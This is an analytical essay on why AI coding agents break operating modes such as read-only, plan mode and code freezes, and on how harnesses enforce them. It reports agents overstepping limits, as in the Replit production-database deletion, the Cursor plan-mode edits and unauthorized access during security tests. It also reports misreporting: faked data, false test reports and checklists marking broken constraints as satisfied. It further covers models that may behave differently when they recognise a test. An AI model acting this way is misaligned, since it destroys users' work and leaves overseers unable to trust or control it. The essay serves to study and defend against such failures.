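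Making an agent deliberate may not prevent failure. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), some agents had to question themselves when tempted, while others could choose whether to. Mandatory deliberation raised the odds of failure slightly, by 10%, which would turn a 20% risk into about 21.6%. The agents' stated reasons also shifted from impulse toward weighing costs and benefits.

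If an agent writes down its mode and then violates it, repeating "you are in read-only mode" adds little. The mode text could instead state that finishing the task is never grounds for an exception and name who can lift the restriction, though these studies don't test that wording. Agents broke rules much less often when the user stated them, which suggests putting the mode in the instructions rather than in a project file.

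Some reasoning that looks like an excuse may be a misunderstanding. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested whether models followed a strategy rule in poker, and found that putting the rule in the prompt didn't reliably improve adherence. Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, seemed to know the rule but have difficulty applying it. Likewise, an agent that reasons that a one-character change isn't really an edit may have misunderstood the mode. A clearer definition of "edit" would help that agent, but not one that knows it is making an exception.

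### Training models to consult their instructions

Developers can also train models to return to their instructions while they reason. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) first showed in *RecaLLM* why this might be necessary. They asked small models to look up a value in a long list, either directly or after solving a math problem that gave the right entry. With contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80.6% of the time when it answered directly and 27.1% when it had to reason first. In a follow-up with correctly solved problems, they inserted the correct entry's label into the reasoning, but the model still copied the value correctly only 40.7% of the time. The values were random strings, so copying the name of a mode should be much easier.

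Whitecross and Rahimi then trained models to insert marked quotations from the context into their reasoning. Inside a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the context, so every quotation is exact. The training rewarded correct answers and quotations of the relevant passage. On lookups that followed reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones.

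An agent trained this way could quote its mode before each tool call, but an exact quotation can still be out of date. In the five-switch session, the model could accurately quote the switch to agent mode in message 31 even after message 40 had switched it to read-only.

*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) trains models to tag the earlier messages that their reasoning relies on. The training starts with histories cut down to the messages needed for the answer, then moves to full histories. This could help agents follow a mode set earlier in the conversation, provided the training counts a standing restriction as necessary even when the latest request is about something else.

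*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the system prompt and the user's message relate. An agent needs to do this when the system prompt sets plan mode and the user types "good, carry on". The training prompts also include a hint to consider this relationship. Leaving out the hint made little difference on most benchmarks, but made attacks on one security test more successful.

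A model's reasoning can refer to the right instruction and still justify an exception. *interwhen* (2026) therefore adds checks while the model runs. The aim is for the model either to comply or to give no solution. The paper counts a sequence of reasoning and tool calls as compliant only if no rule is broken at any point. Under this definition, an agent that edits `invoices.py` in read-only mode and then restores the file has still broken the rule.

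## Knowing the rule and breaking it

An agent that edits a file in a read-only session may not have known the mode, or it may have known and made the edit anyway. If the mode was missing from the context, or the model couldn't retrieve it, the harness needs to supply it again. If the model could have quoted the mode when it made the edit, supplying it again may not help.

### The argument from recall

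Suppose the agent in the billing session changes line 88. A researcher copies the session as it stood just before the edit, asks the copy which mode it is in, and gets the answer "read-only". The researcher then argues:

1. Just before the edit, the model could state the rule.
2. A model that can state a rule has not forgotten it.
3. The edit broke the rule.
4. Therefore, forgetting did not cause the edit.

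The researcher asks a copy of the agent because asking the original would remind it of its mode. Premise 3 is easy to check when it concerns an edit, because edits appear in the log, but checking it can take judgment when the rule is vaguer.

The argument works if "forgotten" means the model can no longer retrieve the rule. But people also say they forgot a rule when they could have named it if asked but didn't think of it in time. In that sense, premise 2 is false.

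These four steps don't show that the model knowingly disobeyed. It could have known the rule and still concluded that a one-character change wasn't an edit, or that "good, carry on" had lifted the restriction. With other kinds of rule, it could have tried to comply and failed.

### DriftBench

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides large-scale evidence for this argument. Its benchmark, DriftBench, contains 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief sets a research goal, five to eight hard constraints (such as a limit on resources) and three to five banned moves. Seven models, instructed in the system prompt to keep track of the constraints, wrote research proposals to fit the briefs.

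The models worked in four conditions:

- a single request for a proposal
- six turns in which the user just said "Continue."
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component"
- the same pressure, with extra turns after turns 2 and 4 in which the model went back over the brief

Each model handled each brief twice in every condition, and Kruthof analyzed 2,116 runs. After each of turns 1 to 5 in the longer conversations, a copy of the model had to restate the goal, constraints and banned moves word for word. Its answer never entered the real conversation. A language model judge scored how well the final proposal kept to the constraints, from 0 to 4, where 4 meant it respected all of them.

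Kruthof's main measure is the "knows-but-violates" rate:

(pressure runs with recall of at least 80% and a score below 4) / (all pressure runs).

The table shows this rate as measured by each of two judges. The last column shows the average share of a brief's constraints that the proposal did not fully satisfy, according to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Rate, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully satisfied |
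|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

Recall averaged 97.3% on the last probe. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower only because an output limit cut off many of its answers. A model could meet the 80% threshold while omitting one rule, possibly the one it broke. But when Kruthof regraded 304 of the probes more strictly, the number of runs counted as knowing violations only fell from 166 to 165.

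Forgetting, in the sense of failing to retrieve the rule, is therefore a very poor explanation of these results. It was unlikely from the start, because the brief stayed in the context throughout and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window. Kruthof points out that the probe doesn't test memory, because the model can copy the answer from text it still has.

### How serious the violations were

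The label "knows but violates" sounds worse than what usually happened. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 91.1% of the runs that counted as violations scored 3, meaning that the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. A run counts even if the proposal stretches only one of its constraints, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 75.0% although it fully satisfied about 94% of its constraints.

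The rates also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Under pressure, 84.5% of the scores were 3 or 4, and the cutoff falls between them, so a slightly stricter judge produces a much higher rate. The effect of pressure was much more consistent between judges. From the single request to the pressure condition, the average score fell from 3.77 to 3.45 under Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.24 to 2.90 under GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, although in one case it was judging its own work.

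Accumulated pressure doesn't explain all of the violations. Kruthof found that 42.1% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals already fell short at turn 1. The share rose to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%.

Human raters found more serious problems than the judges did. Kruthof and three volunteers rated 110 proposals without knowing which model had written them or under what condition. In the 109 runs used for the comparison, the share with at least one outright violation rose from 7.7% after a single request to 36.6% under pressure. On 486 constraints that both the raters and a language-model judge assessed, the raters found 27 outright violations and the judge found none. So the models sometimes broke the rules outright rather than just stretching them.

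### From proposals to actions

Revising a research proposal is a weak test of whether an agent would make a forbidden edit. An agent in read-only mode can stop before the edit, but a model asked to add another component to a proposal with a resource limit has to satisfy two conflicting demands. It might reasonably take the later request as permission to relax the limit. Kruthof accepts that adapting to the latest request may explain part of the effect, but argues that it can't explain all of it, because the models behaved so differently under identical prompts. That argument isn't decisive, since models could also differ in how readily they give way to the latest request.

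The proposals also failed to satisfy 19.8% of the resource limits but only 2.5% of the prohibitions. The low rate for prohibitions is encouraging for operating modes, which consist mostly of prohibitions, and it contrasts with Gamage's finding that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. But a language model sorted the rules into types, and a ban on a research method may not go against a habit as strong as the habit of fixing bugs.

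Kruthof also ran a small pilot with ten coding briefs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, close to its rate on research proposals, but it also fell short in 19 of 20 runs with a single request, so the pressure didn't cause the failures. GPT-5.4-mini fell short in only 2 of 20 runs under pressure, and no coding run scored below 3. Kruthof doesn't claim that the main finding extends to code.

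### Knowing the rule without knowing of the violation

The models had to end their proposals with a checklist of the constraints, which gives some idea of whether they registered their own violations. In the five commercial models' runs with pressure, the judge found 282 cases where a proposal stretched or broke a constraint. The model's checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marking it as satisfied in 223 and flagging it as a problem in none. The models openly renegotiated a constraint in only two of the 282 cases.

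A model can therefore know a rule, break it, and report that it has complied. The checklists don't show deliberate concealment, because the models didn't flag any of the 4,052 satisfied constraints either and seem to have ticked every box regardless. An agent asked at the end of a session whether it had stayed in read-only mode might likewise answer "yes" without checking its tool calls. The phrase "knows but violates" suggests that the model knows it is breaking the rule, but the data don't establish that.

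### Restating the brief at checkpoints

Making the models restate the brief partway through reduced violations only in some models, and only partly. If the models had failed to retrieve the constraints, this should have removed the violations. Qwen3 235B's knows-but-violates rate fell by about 19 percentage points, to 36.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged in this comparison, had a drop of about 12 points, to 86.8%. The rate hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

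An output limit probably hid some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's improvement. When the limit didn't cut off its final proposal, the model fell short in all 26 runs without checkpoints and in 11 of the 20 runs with them.

Qwen3 235B was more likely to follow the constraints after reciting them in the conversation, even though it could already recite them in every run. The improvements are therefore hard to describe as gains in knowledge. Presumably, reciting the constraints gave them more influence over what the model wrote next.

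In another test, a second model named the broken constraints after each of the first five turns. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B didn't detectably improve, though the estimates are imprecise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell by about 26 percentage points. Ignorance is unlikely to explain violations by models that had just been told which constraints they broke, but inability might, since the user kept asking for additions that made the constraints harder to satisfy.

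### What a correct answer leaves open

The main doubt about all recall probes is whether the model was using the rule when it chose its action. A probe directs the model to its rules, which a request such as "fix line 88" doesn't do. Kruthof acknowledges that the probe measures whether the rules are available under direct questioning, not how much weight they have while the model writes. Of the three senses of knowing a mode, the probe tests only whether the model can state its mode.

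Researchers could test this more precisely by copying the session just before the edit to line 88. They could ask one copy whether changing `<` to `<=` is allowed. If it says yes, the model has misunderstood the mode or believes that the user has lifted it. They could give another copy a one-line reminder of the mode. If the reminder prevents the edit, the rule was available but had too little influence. If the first copy says the edit is forbidden and the second makes it despite the reminder, disobedience is the best explanation.

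### Rules that no longer bind

Zhu and Yuan looked for the same gap between recall and obedience in everyday conversations, where later requests made an earlier rule inconvenient. For example, a user who had asked for exactly three bullet points would later ask about the pros and cons of several approaches. They call this naturalistic social pressure, but the users only ask ordinary follow-up questions and never try to talk the model out of its rule. The study had no comparison group without such questions, so it can't show how many of the failures the pressure caused.

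In the main test, 79 of 875 answers failed. For each failure, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model to list all its active instructions. In 70 cases (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the proportion was similar without it, at 27 of 32 (84.4%).

One of their examples resembles an agent violating its operating mode. A user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product over $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones.

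Some of the 70 failures counted in the 88.6% figure may not be violations, because an answer also had to fulfill the latest request to pass. In a smaller check that scored the two requirements separately, 30 of 70 answers failed the combined test, but only 13 broke the rule.

The main test also probed recall only after failures. To find out whether recall has anything to do with obedience, one also needs to know how often the models could state the rule when they obeyed it. The smaller check included both, and its published percentages imply these counts:

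| | Obeyed the rule | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Could state the rule | 47 | 3 |
| Could not state the rule | 10 | 10 |

Here the models broke the rule in 6% of cases when they could state it and in 50% when they couldn't. Only 3 of the 13 violations (23%) occurred when the model could state the rule, far below 88.6%. The two models with the most violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also account for 19 of the 20 failed probes, so the table may mostly reflect differences between models. But it undermines any general claim that models break rules they remember correctly.

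The ten cases in which a model obeyed a rule but failed to state it are also a problem for recall probes. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended its answer with a word count in brackets, as instructed, but its copy refused to state the instruction. A model may therefore fail a probe because it refuses to reveal its instructions rather than because it has lost the rule.

Some of the remaining failures were due to limited ability. In conversations of 50 turns, six models could state every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five violations involved counting something within the answer, such as its words. A model can know such a rule, try to follow it and miscount. Read-only mode doesn't require counting, so miscounting can't explain why an agent in that mode edits `invoices.py`.

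### The Replit deletion

Cases from real use involve actions but provide much weaker evidence of what the model knew. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent and had declared a "code and action freeze". According to Fortune (2025), the agent changed the live system anyway, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

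Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", as Tom's Hardware reports. The agent admitted a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had panicked. It also admitted ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

The agent could have taken much of this confession from the question, which already mentioned the deletion, the freeze and the lack of permission. The question did not mention the directive about showing changes, so the agent probably had that directive in its context when it answered. But the question only tested recall after the event, so the answer doesn't show that the directive was in the context when the agent deleted the data. The word "panicked" is not evidence of anything in particular.

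The agent also wrongly wrote that restoring the database was impossible, but Lemkin restored it. According to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), which reproduces a report from The Register, Lemkin had already complained of fake data and false reports about tests. He also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. In The Register's account, this appears to refer to a database of invented people, though readers could easily take it to mean the deletion.

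On July 20, Lemkin tried again to freeze the code. He wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit's, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze in their first exchange of the day. The incident shows that the freeze failed but not why, because the agent had no way of knowing about it if the new conversation did not mention it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing a planning-only mode and stronger separation between test and live databases.

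### A second violation after a warning

The Cursor report *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed* contains better evidence that the rule was in the context. The user was working with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a debugging session of about 110,000 tokens. The agent had already edited files in plan mode, and the user had warned it and set the mode back to plan.

The user then reported a broken Python setup. The agent investigated with read-only tools, then tried to install several packages, but the user canceled the command. Next, the agent tried to use administrator rights to delete twelve lines from a deployed file, but failed because it had no password. According to the report, the agent had repeatedly received reminders that plan mode was active and that it "MUST NOT make any edits", including immediately before both attempts.

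If the report is accurate, neither compaction nor the rule being far back in the context explains these attempts. But the agent wrote most of the report itself. It could probably quote the reminders accurately, since it could copy them from its context. Its explanation that it had become "solution-focused" is much less reliable, because the context contains no record of why the model produced a tool call. The report is also inconsistent, since the user writes in the introduction that the agent edited a production file, but the agent writes that the edit failed.

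During a later violation, the user saw the mode button change from "Plan" to "Agent" although they hadn't touched it, and suspected that the harness was switching modes in response to harmless comments. If so, the agent might have been following its current mode. The reminder also told the agent to go ahead if the user wanted it to start executing the plan, so the agent may have misread a comment as permission.

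About a week later, the user reported no further violations despite heavy use, and noticed that Claude Opus was more cautious and that GPT and Gemini models seemed to be too. That models from three companies improved at the same time suggests that Cursor had changed its harness or prompts. If so, the earlier violations were not due only to the models' unwillingness to obey.

### Apologies and earlier statements

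Asking an agent why it broke a rule can still be useful. Breunig (2026) reports in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that asking often uncovers a forgotten piece of context from hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then check. But an apology reveals little, because a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even when it has done good work. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be annoyed.

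Breunig also quotes the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models as of November 2026. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model about its welfare, it indicated that it didn't fully trust its self-reports. That statement is also a self-report, but Anthropic had another reason for doubt, because some of the model's answers repeated wording from the internet almost exactly.

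A statement made before the action is better evidence that a model had the rule available than an apology made afterward. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a report on Google's AI developer forum, describes an agent that asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn. In its visible reasoning, the agent had described itself as "Awaiting User Confirmation". It wrote this before the edit, and nobody had accused it of anything, so the model evidently had the information that it needed permission. The harness could have prevented the edit by ending the turn at the question.

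### What system cards report

Developers can examine a model's activations, so they can look for signs of knowledge while the model acts. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve the user's goals. The company's analysis of the activations indicates that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

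This is the most direct evidence that an agent can break a rule while representing its action as wrong, but it isn't evidence about operating modes. A model could represent deleting a database as wrong in any session, whereas changing line 88 is wrong only because the session is read-only.

Anthropic also tested whether such representations affect behavior. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes features for "transgressive action", where a feature is an activation pattern that researchers associate with a concept. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of that card, strongly amplifying these features made the model less likely to take the unsafe action. The proposed explanation is that the features represent both the action and its bad connotations, and at high strength the connotations trigger a refusal. If so, the connotations were already present in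 ordinary runs but too weak to stop the model.

Steering the model toward caution or perfectionism also reduced destructive behavior, apparently by making it deliberate more. This is hard to explain as simply ignorance or disobedience, because the same information can influence the model more or less depending on its state.

Reported rates of violation vary with the test. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that actions of concern occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that they were aimed at completing the user's task. Most of those outputs probably gave the model no reason to exceed its permissions, so the figure does not measure how often it does so when it has one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test designed to create such a reason by giving a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards,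 went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test does not show whether the older model had lost track of its limits or ignored them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model could have passed a recall probe by repeating its instructions and still been wrong about its situation. This was at least partly a failure of knowledge, and the people running the tests caused it.

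Test results may also overstate how well models obey their operating mode. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses how Anthropic scores whether a model internally treats a situation as a test. On a scale from 1 to 10, a score of 2 to 5 means that evidence of this state is weak or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect the state to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema argues, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behavior, so an agent that respects its permissions in a test might not do so in ordinary use.

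The same scale could help with the main doubt about recall probes. Researchers could score the state "this session is read-only", rather than "this is a test", just before a tool call. If the model then made a forbidden edit, a score of 1 would suggest that it didn't know the mode, while a score between 2 and 5 might mean that it represented the mode without using it. Even a score of 6 would depend on a judge's interpretation of the activations, so researchers would still need to change the activations and see whether the edit disappeared.

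## Modes enforced by the harness

A mode is harness-enforced if the harness refuses forbidden actions. If the harness refuses an edit to line 88 of `invoices.py`, for example, the file stays unchanged, whether the model lost track of the mode, misread it or ignored it. A prompt-based mode limits the agent only through text, which the model might not follow. Many products mix the two, and users can't tell from a mode's name in the menu which limits the harness enforces.

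### Five means of enforcement

The weakest way for a harness to enforce a mode is to remind the model of it repeatedly. This keeps a recent statement of the mode in the context, which helps moderately, but it can't block a tool call.

A second model can review actions before they run, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. It can evaluate actions that nobody listed in advance, but it can be wrong, so the harness guarantees only that the action gets a review.

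A harness can also refuse calls by rule. A Claude Code user can write a deny rule for commands that begin with `git push`, and the harness then refuses every matching call in every mode. According to Anthropic, the harness itself applies these rules, and nothing in a prompt changes what it allows. In October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file-writing tools refuse any path outside the working directories (Anthropic, 2026).

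If a deny rule covers a whole tool, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. The rule blocks only that tool, so an agent without an editing tool may still be able to change files through a command line.

The strongest way to enforce a mode is an operating-system sandbox, which limits what a program can touch while it runs. Unlike a rule about commands, a sandbox doesn't depend on interpreting each command correctly beforehand. But *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) points out that a sandbox restricts access by path and operation, regardless of intent. If the project folder is writable, the sandbox allows a repair there whether or not the user wants it. The paper catalogs 30 design decisions, based on building one harness and trying ten others.

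| Means | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The context contains a recent statement of the mode | Whether the model follows it |
| Review by a second model | The action gets a review before it runs | Wrong judgments |
| Refusal by rule | Matching calls don't run | Calls the rule doesn't cover |
| Removing a tool | The model can't call that tool | Other tools with the same effect |
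| Sandbox | The program can't reach what the sandbox blocks | Unwanted changes in places it may reach |

The order is only rough. A second model may catch more harmful actions than a short list of rules does, but a rule gives the same result for the same call every time.

Plan mode is harder to enforce than read-only mode because the agent has to write a plan. If the plan is a file, removing the editing tool would block the plan along with the forbidden edits, so the harness has to allow edits to the plan file and refuse all others.

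### Claude Code's plan mode in 2025 and 2026

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) describes how the mode worked in December 2025. When a session entered plan mode, the harness inserted a prompt instructing the agent to edit only the plan file, with priority over all other instructions. The prompt also laid out four phases of work, from understanding the request to writing the final plan, and the harness repeatedly reminded the agent that the mode was read-only. The agent still had its tools for writing files and apparently used the ordinary editing tool on its plan. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only but found no enforcement beyond the prompts.

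In *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, published by May 2026, the pseudonymous developer eyesofish reached the same conclusion from the source code. Nothing in the permission checks blocked a tool in plan mode. But eyesofish adds that the harness handled edits just as it did in default mode, which asks the user about unfamiliar operations. A user who had not approved edits in advance would presumably still have seen a permission prompt before an edit. For that user, the old plan mode was an ask-before-acting mode with extra instructions to the model. Ronacher normally worked with permission prompts turned off, and for people who did that, the instructions were the only restraint.

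By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a firmer rule, under which edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where permission bypass is available. Bypass counts as available even if the user has only added it to the list of modes and never switched to it.

If both earlier accounts are right, the change came after the version eyesofish examined and before late November 2026. These accounts don't give a more precise date because eyesofish doesn't name the version.

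The exception may affect many people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That share may have fallen since August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Ronacher's description may still be largely accurate for people who use bypass mode.

Shell commands have their own rules, because an agent often needs to run some of them to make a plan. Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

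- In interactive terminal sessions with bypass available, almost all planning commands run without a prompt or a review.
- If auto mode is available and its review of planning is on, which is the default, the classifier approves or blocks the commands.
- Otherwise, the user has to approve any command outside a built-in set of read-only ones.

So the firm guarantee covers edits made with the file tools. For commands, plan mode relies mostly on the classifier or the user to judge.

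### The order of the checks

A harness with several kinds of rule also needs to apply them in a set order. Anthropic gives that order for the Agent SDK, a kit for building other programs on Claude Code. Suppose the billing agent runs in such a program in plan mode and calls the editing tool on line 88.

1. Hooks run first. These are checks the developer has written, and any of them can refuse the edit.
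2. The harness looks for a matching deny rule. If it finds one, it refuses the edit, even if a hook approved it.
3. It looks for a matching ask rule, which would send the edit to the developer's approval function.
4. It applies the permission mode. In plan mode, this edit goes to the approval function.
5. In other modes, an allow rule could approve the edit at this point. In plan mode it can't.
6. The approval function decides any call that the earlier steps have not settled.

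Deny rules hold in every mode, and a standing permission to edit files doesn't override plan mode. If the harness checked allow rules before the mode, one old permission could disable much of plan mode without the user noticing.

In these programs, plan mode guarantees only that the approval function receives the edit. If a developer's function approves everything, plan mode does not block any edits.

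### Helper agents

Enforcement can guard against a main agent delegating a repair without mentioning that the session is read-only. When a Claude Code session is in plan mode, its helpers run in plan mode too, even if their own definitions would let them edit freely. Anthropic does this so that delegating work doesn't bypass review of the plan. A helper told to "find and fix the comparison" may still not know the mode, but its edit goes to the approval function like any other.

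Manual mode doesn't carry over to helpers in the same way. A developer can define a helper to run in a mode that accepts edits automatically, even when the main session asks before making them. A user who sees "manual" in the status bar might not expect that.

In auto mode, the classifier also checks a helper's task before the helper starts, its actions as it works, and its work and report at the end. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. The helper has already acted by then, so this check can only limit what happens next.

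### Other products

xAI's coding agent has one of the clearest limits. Until the user approves the plan, the harness rejects edits to anything but the session's plan file. The user must still review the plan in the agent's automatic and always-approve modes. Claude Code's terminal sessions, by contrast, lift the block on edits whenever bypass is available, even if it isn't turned on.

Cursor seems to have moved from text instructions toward enforcement. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, the user Arya_Bhatt reported that the agent could be prompted to write files in plan mode, and asked for limits at the system level. Cursor replied, in May 2026 or earlier, that plan mode would now edit only Markdown files. That limit would protect `invoices.py`, but not a documentation project, whose product is its Markdown files.

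Cursor earlier advised users in *Plan mode triggers code changes* to start a new chat for plan mode. This suggests that the old limit depended at least partly on the model obeying it, because a rule that the harness applies to every edit wouldn't weaken as the conversation grew.

Codex separates the two kinds of limit more openly, with a plan prompt for the model and a sandbox setting that the user chooses independently. The two limits can differ. For example, the prompt allows tests that write to caches, which a strictly read-only sandbox would presumably block.

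Snowflake lists the actions permitted in its plan mode, but users can't tell from the list whether the harness blocks all other actions or the model has to refrain from them.

Projects can add their own limits, though few seem to do so in the files that instruct their agents. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public projects and found permission limits in fewer than 1%, compared with 33% of files that define automated workflows on GitHub. The figure for agents rests on only 31 confirmed cases and a search program that Madatha calls fragile, and some projects may set limits in separate settings files. Still, it fits the impression that most projects tell their agents what not to do without enforcing those instructions.

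### A small error rate over 500 actions

Suppose a session contains 500 actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking a prompt-based mode. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

An agent that behaves correctly 99.9% of the time would then break its mode in about 39% of sessions.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Most actions in a read-only session are reads, which carry no risk, so the danger is concentrated in a few steps, such as step 9 of the billing session. One mistake also tends to lead to others. A model that has taken "carry on" as permission will probably keep editing, and a summary that omits the mode affects every later action.

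Clustering lowers the share of sessions with a breach. At these rates, sessions average 0.5 breaches each. If breaches came in groups of ten, only 5% of sessions would contain any, though those sessions would be much worse. The share can't exceed 50% under any pattern of dependence, because each affected session contains at least one breach. So 39% is near the top of the possible range.

If the harness stops 99% of forbidden attempts, the chance of a breach per action falls to 0.001%, and the share of sessions with a breach falls to about 0.5%. Independence is even less plausible here, because a rule with a gap misses the same kind of call every time. An agent whose task requires such calls may run into the gap in every session.

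### StateGate's argument and its evidence

*StateGate* builds a general argument on similar arithmetic. It contrasts a rule in prose, which works only if the model responds to it, with a rule in symbolic form, which a program checks against evidence such as files and logs. With m rules and a context of size C, the chance that an agent complies with all the prose rules is

q₁(C) × q₂(C) × … × qₘ(C),

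where each q is the chance that the agent follows one rule. For symbolic rules the chance is

(1 − δ)ᵐ,

where δ is the chance that the checking program gets one rule wrong. The second expression doesn't contain C, so a longer context makes no difference to it.

The contrast depends on three assumptions. The first is a strong form of attention dilution, in which the chance of following a prose rule never rises as the context grows and eventually approaches zero. The second is that the agent follows or ignores each rule independently of the others. The third is that δ is zero, which is the basis for the paper's claim of perfect compliance. With five rules and a δ of 1%, compliance would be 95%. *StateGate* measures none of these. The first assumption also goes further than the evidence on weakening, because some models kept following their rules over long conversations. A harness can also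 restate a rule near the end of the context.

When a stage fails its check, StateGate runs it again with a list of what was missing. If the stage keeps failing, StateGate stops the whole run. With a perfect checker, the system can therefore guarantee that no run passes a checkpoint without the required evidence, but not that the run finishes. That would be enough for read-only mode, because an agent that stops has not edited anything.

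The measurements come from one task, a security audit of a program with a hidden flaw in its login checks. Four setups attempted it: a single long prompt, a workflow without checks, a workflow with some checks between stages, and StateGate. Only StateGate found the flaw. The workflow with some checks produced 25,232 readable source files and analyzed 19 of them, while StateGate produced 178 and analyzed them all.

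The difference is large, but the paper reports only one result per setup, so it could be partly due to chance. StateGate also gave each stage a separate agent that saw only that stage's instructions and tools, which may have helped as much as the checks did. The task tested whether agents carried out required steps, not whether they obeyed prohibitions.

*StateGate* also gives a useful test for whether a rule can be removed from the prompt. A program must be able to decide whether the agent has obeyed the rule, lasting evidence must exist, the rule must apply beyond a single stage, and deleting the sentence must lose no meaning. "No edits until I approve the plan" meets the first three conditions. It arguably fails the last, because the agent also learns from it that the user currently wants a plan. By that test, the sentence should stay in the prompt even if the harness blocks edits.

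### Experiments that compare the two

In a very small comparison by Joshi, with ten runs per option, a model tended to repeat its closing message in different words after calling the tool that ended its work. Telling it in the prompt not to repeat itself didn't lower the rate, and neither did also rewording the tool's result. A rule in the code that displays messages removed the repetition, but only by keeping the duplicate off the screen, whereas a forbidden edit has to be stopped before it happens.

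For a larger comparison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which outside content contained harmful instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode. The model was the same, so the drop probably comes from the protections around it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterward.

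Attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's latest models with bypass on and no extra safeguards (0.09% on average) than against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. In auto mode, no attack on the Anthropic models succeeded. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the enforcement in these tests. But these rates don't apply to mode violations, because an agent that edits a file in read-only mode usually isn't under attack.

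None of these experiments is a direct test, which would give agents the same tasks under four conditions: the mode stated only in the prompt, enforced only by the harness, both, or neither. Such a test would count forbidden changes, refused calls and finished tasks.

### Is enforcement the only thing that counts?

Madatha argues that an unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another unpredictable component, so limits on agents should be ordinary code. This argument is strong for irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database. A team that declares a code freeze would do much better to withdraw the agent's access than to type a warning in capitals. The argument is weaker for operating modes in general, because enforcement can't deliver everything they require.

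A harness can't always tell whether a command is read-only. Claude Code keeps a built-in list of read-only commands, including `ls`, `grep` and some forms of `git`. `find` is on the list because it searches for files, but it also has an option to delete what it finds, so in manual mode the harness asks for approval when that option appears. It also asks when it can't fully analyze a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

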